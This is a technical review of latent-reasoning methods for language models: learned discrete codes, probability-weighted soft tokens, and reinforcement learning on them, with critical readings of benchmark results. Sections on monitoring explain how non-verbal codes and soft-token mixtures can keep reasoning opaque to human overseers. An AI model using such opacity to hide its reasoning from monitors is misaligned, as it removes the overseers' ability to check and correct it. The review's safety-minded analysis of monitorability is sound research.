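The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. MATH-500 and AIME 2025 contain competition math problems, with harder ones in AIME 2025. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science. Average token counts, including the response, are in brackets.

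| Benchmark | Trained on answers only | Written chain, with RL | Codes, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 85.8% (394) | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 54.9% (298) | 58.4% (496) | 60.8% (225) |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 39.4% (499) | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 18.9% (2,745) | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) |

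Scores with codes are close to those with a written chain on every benchmark, and the gap is much smaller than it was for the all-code models in the previous section. It is nine problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and two out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model similarly scores 94.6% on MATH-500 with codes and 95.0% with a written chain. Ramji and colleagues claim up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, but that figure is 1,671 divided by 144, and both counts include the response as well as the reasoning.

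It is harder to tell how much of this improvement comes from the codes. The warm-up alone takes the 8B model to 88.0% on MATH-500. Stepwise Internalization, an older method that deletes the written steps during training and puts nothing in their place, reaches 88.6% at about the same length. The codes score slightly higher than it does on AlpacaEval and HotpotQA, and their lead is larger with a 4B model. Reinforcement learning then adds 2.8 points on MATH-500, but Ramji and colleagues didn't apply it to Stepwise Internalization or to the model trained on answers only, so some of the final gain could be unrelated to the codes. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up scores 82.0%, just below the original model's 82.4%, so it isn't enough to make random embeddings useful.

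### How much reasoning moves into the response

On AIME, the model with codes averages 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of them can be codes, so at least 3,310, or 96%, are ordinary text. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so the model must be doing much of its reasoning in the text that the method treats as the response.

Reinforcement learning made this more pronounced. After the warm-up, the model averaged 2,195 tokens on AIME and scored 20.0%. After reinforcement learning, it wrote at least 1,100 more tokens of text and scored 24.4%. The original Qwen3-8B, with no codes or extra training, scored 23.3% with 3,981 tokens. These percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 30 problems. Out of 90 attempts, the model with codes would then have 22 correct answers after reinforcement learning, the original model 21, and the written chain 23. The AIME results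 therefore provide almost no evidence that the codes help on hard problems, though they do suggest that the model goes back to writing text when a problem needs long working.

On MATH-500, by contrast, the codes and response together average 144 tokens, fewer than the 394 that the answers-only model writes, so the text itself is shorter. *Thinking Without Words* does not report the lengths of the codes and response separately, and its printed examples vary in how much working the response shows. Asked for the sum of $n^2/2^n$, the model writes its codes, then states the relevant identity and substitutes one half, which a reader can check. Asked how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that sum to 20, it writes its codes and then only "1116". The answer is right, but the written chain needs two cases and several counts, none of which appear in the response.

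### Whether the codes form a language

Ramji and colleagues cite the codes' frequencies as one sign of a learned "reasoning language". The codes start out equally common. During reinforcement learning, code F becomes far more common than the others, and the final frequencies resemble Zipf's law, the pattern in natural language where the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. *Learning Efficient Latent Reasoning with Abstract Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version by Ramji, Naseem and Astudillo, made a somewhat weaker claim, reporting only "non-uniform usage" that resembled a power law.

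Skewed frequencies are weak evidence that the codes carry meaning. Random letters broken up by random spaces also produce "words" that roughly follow a power law, and a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples can amplify codes it happened to use more often early on. Sixty-four codes are also too few to distinguish a power law reliably from other skewed distributions. The experiments on vocabulary size are more informative, with scores generally rising as the vocabulary grew from one code to 64, then levelling off or falling. With a single code, only the length of the trace can vary, so the improvement from adding codes suggests that the choice among them affects scores.

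Two further tests damage the trace before the model responds. One shuffles the codes, and the other keeps only the first 32 and inserts the closing marker. The scores for intact codes differ by up to 0.9 points between experiments, and the table uses the main results.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on answers only | Codes intact | Codes shuffled | First 32 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
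| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 52.4 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

The order of the codes clearly matters, since shuffling them removes nearly all of the MATH-500 gain over the original model. The original model also reasons before answering, using 1,205 tokens on average. The drop from shuffling is larger after reinforcement learning (7.8 points) than after the warm-up alone (4.2 points), as one would expect if only the later stage selects useful sequences.

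On all three benchmarks, the model does worse with shuffled codes than a model trained only on answers, which never learned any codes. If shuffling only removed helpful information, the score should fall to roughly the answers-only level. On MATH-500 it falls three points further, so the unfamiliar sequence probably also disrupts the response. Some of the 7.8-point drop would then come from this disruption rather than from lost reasoning.

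Ramji and colleagues also shuffled written chains, which lowered the score by 11.0 points, and conclude that text is more sensitive to order. But they moved whole steps of the text, whereas they shuffled the codes one by one. Shuffling individual words would presumably have lowered the written chain's score much more. The truncation test has a similar problem. Thirty-two tokens are at least a quarter of any code trace but only a tiny part of a typical written one, so the written chain's larger loss is unsurprising. Cutting the codes also removes positions for computation, so cutting even meaningless filler might lower the score. Keeping 64 codes gives 87.1% on MATH-500, which shows that the later positions contribute something but doesn't show what.

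None of these tests shows what any code means. Someone who shuffled sentences in an unknown language might see a native speaker struggle, but still couldn't translate them. Ramji and colleagues did not try the more direct test of substituting codes from another problem. Whether a model needs its latent steps at all also has to be tested. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that the latent tokens in Coconut and a related method, CODI, were often unnecessary for the model's predictions.

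### Discrete codes as an interface for monitoring

Ramji and colleagues suggest that the codes provide a new interface for monitoring, because they expose a short, structured segment that researchers can analyse. They cite *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that systems that "think" in human language let overseers look for signs of an intent to misbehave. The codes are not in human language, so an overseer cannot look for such signs in a trace that begins F, C, BA.

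Discrete codes have practical advantages over raw vectors. A monitor can store a code trace exactly, count its codes, compare it with other traces and swap one code for another. With enough labelled examples, it could also learn which patterns tend to precede bad responses. Such a classifier might give a useful warning, but it wouldn't explain the warning, and it could miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its examples. A fixed dictionary wouldn't help much either, because the same 64 codes are used for combinatorics and for an apology over a forgotten birthday, so their meaning, if they have one, must depend heavily on context. The assignments also seem arbitrary. After the full training, code F is far more common than any other, but without the warm-up, code T is the most common and several others are close behind. Each newly trained model would therefore probably need its own dictionary.

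There is also a risk of treating a sampled code as a word. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without verbalizing it. A run of 128 codes allows 128 consecutive passes through the network with no words in between. Those passes are opaque to a human monitor, even though the program can print a token after each one.

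In an undated follow-up post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo concede much of this. They don't yet have a way to monitor the codes in terms a person can understand, and they say that studying the embeddings in isolation doesn't give the understanding of context that a safety assessment needs. They argue in defence that written chains aren't reliably faithful either, so their legibility is mostly superficial. Users can choose codes when cost matters, or words when they need to read the reasoning.

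A written chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete record of the computation to be useful. *Thinking Without Words* includes an example that asks for the altitude from vertex A to side b in a triangle ABC with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15. By the usual convention, side b ends at A, so the question makes no sense. The model that reasons in text notes the contradiction in its chain, decides to treat b as side BC, and mentions that interpretation in its response before giving 12. The model that reasons in codes also gives 12, but its response states without explanation that BC has length 14, although under the usual labels BC is 13 and the altitude to it is about 12.9.

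## Soft tokens: feeding back a weighted mixture of words

A model that writes learned codes still has to pick one at each step and drop the alternatives. A soft token requires no new vocabulary and no choice. The model computes its next-word probabilities as usual, and the program feeds back the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{|V|} p_k\, e_k$$

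Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$, and $e_k$ is its embedding. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the mixture always lies between existing embeddings.

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The soft token is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.4). A log that keeps only the most likely word would record the first word, although the model received (0.7, 0.4). It would record the same word for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which give a soft token of (0.99, 0.02). Someone reading the log couldn't tell whether the recorded word was nearly certain or only moderately likely, or see which other words were in the mixture.

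### Soft Thinking and its stopping rule

In Soft Thinking (May 2025), Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to existing reasoning models without further training. The model generates soft tokens until its most probable next token is the marker that ends the thinking phase, then writes its answer in ordinary sampled words. Each soft token mixes only the most probable tokens, with their weights rescaled. Mixing fifteen tokens worked best for QwQ-32B, and ten worked best for two DeepSeek models.

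Coconut feeds back the hidden state itself, but this is hard to do in a large model without retraining. Small models usually use one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores, so a hidden state resembles a valid input, but models above about 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ-32B its own hidden states, it solved none of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 and ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens every time. It solved two when they fed back an unweighted average of the five most likely words, and 22 when they fed back the probability-weighted mixture. With a rule for stopping early, the mixture raised the total to 25.

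The rule, called Cold Stop, is there because the models never saw mixtures in training, and long soft traces can degenerate into repetition. At each step, the program computes the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.10. Cold Stop inserts the end-of-thinking marker if the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. One step above the threshold resets the count. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and runs of 128 to 1,024 steps. Hundreds of near-certain words in a row are more typical of a loop than of a finished argument, so Cold Stop probably works mainly by detecting loops, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as stopping once the model is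 confident.

### Accuracy and length

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on four mathematics and science benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond) and three coding benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench). The table gives averages.

| Model | Tasks | Text accuracy | Soft accuracy | Text tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Maths and science | 83.8% | 86.3% | 6,472 | 5,719 |
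| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Maths and science | 81.3% | 83.0% | 4,995 | 3,875 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Maths and science | 81.3% | 82.4% | 4,486 | 3,683 |
| QwQ-32B | Coding | 85.7% | 86.2% | 4,899 | 4,110 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Coding | 83.2% | 84.1% | 4,744 | 3,834 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Coding | 83.1% | 83.8% | 4,472 | 3,741 |

The accuracy gains are small and depend heavily on AIME. QwQ-32B solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems with soft tokens, compared with an average of 23.1 over 16 sampled runs in text, which accounts for about two thirds of the model's 2.5-point gain. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result from 16 combinations of entropy threshold and run length, while the text baseline had no comparable settings to tune.

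The token counts cover only problems that the model solved, so they can mislead about which version uses fewer tokens overall. On AIME, removing Cold Stop lowered the average length of correct solutions from 10,627 tokens to 9,457, but raised the average over all problems from 11,445 to 12,991.

A replication on QwQ-32B in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) confirmed the shorter traces but not the higher accuracy. On MATH-500, text scored 97.1% with 4,326 tokens, and ten-word mixtures scored 96.5% with 4,222. When the program could stop early, the mixtures scored 96.8% with 4,056 tokens, so early stopping provided more than half of the saving. On AIME 2024, text scored 77.3% with 13,445 tokens, and the best soft run scored 76.3% with 11,818.

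### The argument that a mixture follows several paths

Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to soft tokens letting the model explore several lines of reasoning at once. In one of their examples, the model multiplies 43 by 34. At two consecutive steps, its probabilities are split between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, and a few steps later it settles on 4. They interpret this as exploration spread over several soft tokens. But multiplying by either number first leads to 1,462, so the example can't show that keeping both options helped.

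Their mathematical argument starts from ordinary sampling. The probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ is a sum over every chain it might have written. Written out for the first reasoning token only, with $p_k$ and $e_k$ as before, the sum and its approximation are

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k \Pr(y \mid x, e_k) \;\approx\; \Pr\Big(y \;\Big|\; x, \sum_k p_k\, e_k\Big)$$

The equality is exact, but the approximation replaces an average of outputs with a single output computed from the average input. Repeating this approximation at every step reduces $|V|^m$ possible chains of $m$ tokens to one chain of $m$ soft tokens.

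The approximation would be exact if the answer's probability were a linear function of the input embedding. Suppose the model multiplies by 4 with probability 0.6 and then answers correctly 90% of the time, and multiplies by 30 with probability 0.4 and then answers correctly 80% of the time. The exact sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. A linear function would also return 0.86 for the blended input, but a deep network is not linear and could return a very different value. The error tends to grow with the spread of the embeddings around their average. The approximation is therefore good when one word has nearly all the probability and there is hardly a second path to follow, and least reliable when two words compete. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument approvingly but acknowledge that it fails for spread-out distributions.

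Even a perfect approximation would not by itself explain higher accuracy, because the left-hand side is also the distribution of answers from ordinary sampled chains. If both sides were equal, a model that sampled its answer from these probabilities would be right equally often with soft tokens and with text. With soft tokens, it could do better by favouring the most probable answer, which would amount to a majority vote over all possible chains in a single run. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do this.

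### Evidence that the top word dominates

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues at Baidu (2025) tested how a model responds to a mixture. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and 2025 and compared the model's next prediction when given the full soft token, its top word alone, or its second word alone. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap. The mixture's prediction was usually almost the same as the top word's, but its divergence from the second word's was often near the maximum. Some of the agreement with the top word is inevitable, because many soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one word.

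Their next experiment controls for this. They picked steps where the top two words led to clearly different predictions and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which projects each layer's state onto the vocabulary, and counted how many of the resulting words also appeared when the model received each word alone. The overlap rose for both words in the first two or three layers. After that, the top word's overlap climbed to 100% while the second word's declined, though not to zero, because the two continuations share some words. The network therefore seems to start on both paths and drop one within a single pass. The logit lens only shows candidates for the next word, so it could miss traces of the second path that the model stores in another form and uses later.

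Wu and colleagues also checked longer stretches of reasoning. They wrote out the top word at each soft step and compared this transcript with the model's output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. The transcript matched the greedy text much more closely than ordinary sampled text did, though the match weakened as the trace grew longer.

They explain this as a feedback loop, which they call the "Greedy Pitfall". The top word determines the next prediction, so the next soft token continues from that word, and no random draw ever selects the second word instead. If a trace contained ten independent forks, each split 0.6 to 0.4, sampled text would take the likelier branch at all ten only 0.6% of the time. A soft trace dominated by its top word would do so every time. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which would explain why plain soft thinking scores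 below sampled text.

*SeLaR* (Fu and Luo, 2026) also compared plain soft thinking with sampled and greedy text, taking its 32B results from an earlier paper. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks for Wu and colleagues and five for Fu and Luo, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Study and model | Sampled text | Greedy text | Plain soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
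| Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Fu and Luo, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.0% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Fu and Luo, Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Fu and Luo, Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 83.2% | 80.2% |

(The individual soft scores in the first row average 71.5%, not the printed 72.1%.)

Soft tokens score below sampled text in all six comparisons. In four of them, greedy text also scores well below sampled text, and soft tokens score close to greedy text or between the two, as the greedy explanation predicts. But for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, greedy text scores slightly above sampled text, and soft tokens score more than two points below both. Greediness can't explain that loss, which may come from the unfamiliar inputs, since no model in the table was trained on mixtures.

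The stopping rule may explain part of the disagreement between Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' code but mention only the end-of-thinking marker as a reason to stop. Their QwQ-32B score on LiveCodeBench, 57.7%, is close to the 57.0% that Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop, and well below the 62.7% they got with it.

### Adding randomness

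If the missing random draw is the problem, restoring it should help. Wu and colleagues add random noise to the weights before mixing, using a method called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Each $g_i$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the weight concentrates on one word. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With noise of 0.2, 1.5 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.23, 0.77 and less than 0.01. The second word now has the largest weight, and the soft token moves from (0.7, 0.4) to about (0.23, 0.77).

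With Gumbel noise, each word's chance of getting the largest weight equals its original probability. In the example, the three words get the largest weight in 60%, 30% and 10% of draws. The randomised method therefore samples a leading word in the ordinary way and mixes in some of the other words. Any improvement over plain soft thinking could come from the sampling alone, so the relevant comparison is with sampled text.

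In that comparison, randomised soft tokens gained 1.1 points on the DeepSeek model, 1.3 on QwQ-32B and 1.6 on Skywork-OR1-32B. The last two gains are calculated from the individual scores; the printed averages are lower than those scores imply and would give 0.7 and 0.4. Another kind of noise, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, beat plain soft thinking on all three models but did not consistently beat sampled text. Depending on the setting, it either made the weights nearly one-hot or left them close to the original probabilities.

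Zheng and colleagues got a different result when they used the Gumbel method, at the same noise temperature, on three smaller models without training them. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 runs on each, it scored lower than sampled text on all three models: 56.3% against 58.1% on a 1.5B model, 25.0% against 25.8% on a 3B model, and 73.4% against 73.6% on a 7B model. The benefit may depend on model size, but it is not reliable.

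Wu and colleagues also report that base models from 0.5B to 7B parameters solve more MATH-500 problems with randomised soft tokens than with text when given several attempts, up to 32. They call this "stronger exploration potential". The result shows more useful variety between attempts, which is different from following several paths within one attempt.

### Later evidence on both sides

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues support the single-path account. At every fiftieth step of a soft trace, they replaced the soft token with its top word and compared the hidden states the two produced. For QwQ-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This is partly because the soft tokens, on average, put nearly all their weight on one word. Their average entropy was 0.18, about the same as for two words weighted 96% and 4%. When the weights were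 more evenly spread, the competing tokens were often prepositions, punctuation marks or formatting characters. Following both "(" and "{", for example, would not mean pursuing two strategies for solving a problem.

They then removed the differences in weight by giving the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal shares. By the middle layers, the hidden states again came close to those for the top word alone, so the network must be using the context to select a word. The extra words still seem to affect the reasoning, mostly for the worse. With three equally weighted words, QwQ-32B scored 94.0% on MATH-500 and used 5,388 tokens, compared with 97.1% and 4,326 for text. The unweighted average that Zhang and colleagues tried on AIME also failed almost completely.

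Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blame next-word pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one token. They fed equal mixtures of random words into public snapshots of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. The uncertainty at the last layer started near its maximum and fell gradually during pretraining. Small models they trained from scratch with Coconut-style vectors did keep several candidates open on a graph-search task, and removing the vectors cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. So a network can learn to hold several possibilities in one vector, but those vectors were hidden states rather than soft tokens, and the models had never learned to write text.

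Fu and Luo try to preserve the alternatives in an ordinary pretrained model. Their method uses soft tokens only where the model is uncertain, and shifts each one away from the top word's embedding by an amount that grows with entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become weights of about 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18. They tested the method with the logit lens on 200 steps where Qwen3-8B's top two words had similar probabilities. Without the shift, the overlap with the top word rose to about 0.73 in the deep layers, while the overlap with the second word stayed around 0.40. With the shift, the overlap was about 0.55 for the top word and 0.60 for the second.

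*SeLaR* concludes that several paths coexist, because simply swapping the two words would have reversed the original figures. But its overlap figures are averages over 200 steps. If the model followed the top word at half of the steps and the second word at the other half, both averages would be about 0.57, very close to the reported values. The distribution of overlaps at individual steps would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only averages. The push does seem to help accuracy, since removing it lowers Qwen3-8B's average from 83.6% to 75.7%, though most of that difference comes from two sets of 30 problems.

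What is mixed may matter as much as how the network handles the mixture. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that mixing next words may not preserve the variety of complete rationales that separately sampled chains can explore. For example, if two plans for a proof begin with the same ten words, a soft token at the first word would not show how they differ.

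### What a reader can recover from a soft trace

The program builds every soft token from a list of words and weights, so it can save the whole list. With 15 words per step, a trace of 10,000 steps fits in a small file of 150,000 pairs. Anyone with the model's embeddings can then reconstruct the exact inputs. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that soft tokens keep the structure of the vocabulary, unlike hidden-state vectors, which are not constrained by it. If the program adds Gumbel noise, it has to save the weights after the noise, because the model's original probabilities no longer describe the input.

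The list is harder to interpret than to save. In Jerry's problem, suppose one step gives "girl" a weight of 0.51 and "game" 0.42, and the next gives "plays" 0.50 and "needs" 0.40. The list doesn't show which words go together, because the model computed the second pair of weights from the blend of "girl" and "game", not from either word separately. Matching "girl" with "plays" and "game" with "needs" would be a guess. With three candidates per step, four steps allow 81 different phrases, and the weights don't show which of them the model developed, if any.

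Zheng and colleagues point out that different weights can produce the same vector, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions (151,643 and 5,120 in QwQ-32B). If the toy vocabulary had a fourth word at (0, 0), weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would also give (0.7, 0.4), and the network would respond identically to both lists. Two lists are unlikely to produce exactly the same vector when the program mixes only 15 words, but the list still only describes how the program built the input and doesn't show how the network interprets it.

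The simplest readable version is a transcript of the top word at each step. For the multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues print a fluent 96-token solution in this form, compared with 157 tokens for ordinary text, and present it as evidence that soft thinking is easy to interpret. They also claim that the model explores several paths in parallel, which is in tension with the first claim. If the top word dominates each step, the transcript contains nearly everything that affects the next prediction, but there is little parallel search. The search may be real if the other words matter, but then the transcript omits part of the reasoning. When a second path has real influence, the next top word should sometimes continue a candidate that the transcript didn't print, leaving a visible break. A transcript without such breaks is easier to read, but it is also some evidence that the model followed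 only one path.

The experiments suggest that untrained models fall on the readable side of this trade-off, but they don't establish that the transcript is complete. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced one soft token at a time and left the earlier ones soft, so small differences could accumulate over thousands of steps. A stricter test would replace every soft token in a finished trace with its top word and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Someone checking a trace could also focus on the uncertain steps, which Fu and Luo put at about 10% of steps for Qwen3-8B.

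Training could change how a model weights the words in a mixture. After reinforcement learning on soft tokens, Zheng and colleagues found mixtures that gave high weight to both "Yeah" and "No", which they read as a sign that the model was keeping several branches open. They don't test whether both words affected what followed. If both did, a transcript that records only the top word in each mixture would omit one of two opposite replies.

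## Training soft tokens, and mixtures that keep one sampled word

A model that hasn't been trained on soft tokens mostly follows the top word in each one, so one remedy is to train it on mixtures. Without written solutions to copy, the usual method is reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts and makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. Plain soft tokens don't fit this procedure because the prompt determines each of them in turn, so every attempt contains identical reasoning. The model also makes no choices whose probability training could raise.

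In principle, training could instead trace each soft token's effect on the answer back through the whole chain. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, say that this causes memory problems and limited Coconut to six latent steps. They and several other groups reintroduce randomness into the process instead.

### Noise on the input vector

Butt and colleagues compute the soft token as before and then add random noise to it:

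$$\tilde{e}_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k e_k + \sigma n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $n$ is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Different attempts now contain different vectors, and the normal distribution gives each vector a log-probability:

$$\log \pi(\tilde{e}_{t+1}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|\tilde{e}_{t+1} - \sum_k p_k e_k\Big\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

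In the earlier toy example, the soft token was (0.7, 0.4). If noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ moves it to (0.8, 0.2) and the attempt succeeds, training adjusts the model so that its own soft token at that step lies closer to (0.8, 0.2). Moving the model's soft token to (0.75, 0.3), for example, makes (0.8, 0.2) about 1.6 times as likely.

They trained three versions of each model, which reason in ordinary sampled words, noisy soft tokens, or what they call fuzzy tokens. To make fuzzy tokens, they lower the temperature until nearly all the weight falls on the most likely word, then add the same noise as for soft tokens. Each training step used 32 attempts at each of two problems, with a large reward for a correct answer and a small one for a wrong answer in the right format.

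The table shows results on MATH-500 when all the models reason in words at test time. The first number in each cell is pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, here choosing the most likely word at every step. The second is pass@32, the percentage solved at least once in 32 sampled attempts.

| Model and training set | Untrained | Trained on words | Trained on fuzzy tokens | Trained on soft tokens |
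|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

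(Qwen's untrained pass@1 is low partly because of the prompt and answer format.)

Butt and colleagues describe pass@1 as broadly comparable across the three kinds of training, which is generous to soft tokens. In the three rows where the training problems are as hard as the test problems, word training scores more than four points higher than soft training. Soft training scores higher where the models trained on the easier GSM8K problems, because word training made them worse at harder problems, cutting the 8B model's MATH-500 score by more than half.

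Soft and fuzzy training do better than word training on pass@32, mostly because word training lowers the score. It falls below the untrained model in four of the five rows, while soft training stays about the same or gains a few points. One explanation is that soft training keeps more lines of reasoning available. Another is that it changes the model less, which would account for both the smaller pass@1 gains and the preserved variety. Stopping word training early, or penalizing it more for drifting from the original model, would help separate these explanations. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* varies the noise and the temperature in its ablations, which doesn't distinguish between them.

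The fuzzy results also suggest that the mixture isn't what helps. A fuzzy token is essentially one word plus noise, yet fuzzy training matches or beats soft training on about half of these scores. If the benefit came from following several words at once, fuzzy training should have lost most of it.

### Training with soft tokens and reasoning in words

Butt and colleagues tested every trained model with words, soft tokens and fuzzy tokens, each with and without randomness. Words generally worked best, even for models trained on soft tokens. Without randomness, the five soft-trained models had a pass@1 at least as high with words as with soft tokens in 14 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, and 1.1 points higher on average. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the cautious conclusion is that soft-trained models do no worse reasoning in words than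 in soft tokens.

On pass@32, words scored higher than soft tokens in all 15 comparisons. For example, the 3B Llama model trained with soft tokens on GSM8K scored 97.9% on that dataset with words and 94.2% with soft tokens. Part of this advantage probably comes from the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 for words but 0.5 for soft tokens, because a lower temperature makes attempts less varied.

This is the most favourable result for legibility among the soft-token methods. A developer can train the model with mixtures and deploy it with ordinary sampling, so every step fed back into the network is a word in the transcript and needs no decoding. The text can still be unfaithful, like any written chain, and using words at deployment gives up any saving from denser steps. But if soft tokens don't improve accuracy at test time, there is little reason to accept a less readable trace.

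Whether the words stay readable after this training also matters, but Butt and colleagues didn't have people rate the traces. They measured how well the models predicted correct answers to general questions outside mathematics. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 3B Llama model's loss rose from 2.86 per token to 3.19 after training on MATH with words, but only to 2.92 with soft tokens. Qwen's loss rose from 4.67 to 5.62 with words and 5.49 with soft tokens, so soft tokens helped only slightly. Fuzzy training raised Qwen's loss less, to 4.74.

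### Noise on the scores of the words

Zheng and colleagues object that when noise is added to the input vector, a successful vector doesn't show which word's probability training should raise, because different sets of weights can produce the same vector. Noise in thousands of dimensions will also almost certainly push the vector away from anything a mixture of a few words could produce. Their method, SofT-GRPO (November 2025), instead adds Gumbel noise to the words' log-probabilities before mixing, as Wu and colleagues did without training. Zheng and colleagues also cite *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) on the difficulty of extending reinforcement learning to mixtures.

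SofT-GRPO records each word's noisy score, $s_i = \log p_i + g_i$, and treats those scores as the model's choice. After an update changes the probabilities to $p'_i$, the program works out what noise would now have produced the same scores and how likely that noise is:

$$\log \pi'(s) = \sum_i \Big[-(s_i - \log p'_i) - e^{-(s_i - \log p'_i)}\Big]$$

For a word with probability 0.3 and noise of 1.5, the recorded score is about 0.30. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the same score needs noise of only 0.99, which is about 1.4 times as likely. When an attempt succeeds, the first update pushes each word's log-probability in proportion to $1 - e^{-g_i}$, which is upwards for positive noise and downwards for negative noise, so one step can reward several words.

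Zheng and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 problems from DeepScaleR. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Words" means ordinary reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reasoning, and "soft" means SofT-GRPO followed by reasoning in soft tokens.

| Model | Pass@1, words | Pass@1, soft | Pass@32, words | Pass@32, soft | Tokens, words | Tokens, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
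| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.3% | 61.4% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 5,298 | 6,517 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.6% | 32.8% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 5,254 | 712 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.7% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 90.2% | 4,694 | 4,870 |

The models tie with word training on pass@1. Their pass@32 gains are consistent, but most of each model's gain comes from a few problems on three benchmarks that contain only 30 or 40 problems each. On those three, the 1.5B model solved four more problems in total and the 7B model three more. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 1.5B model's advantage over word training was statistically significant in two of four comparisons.

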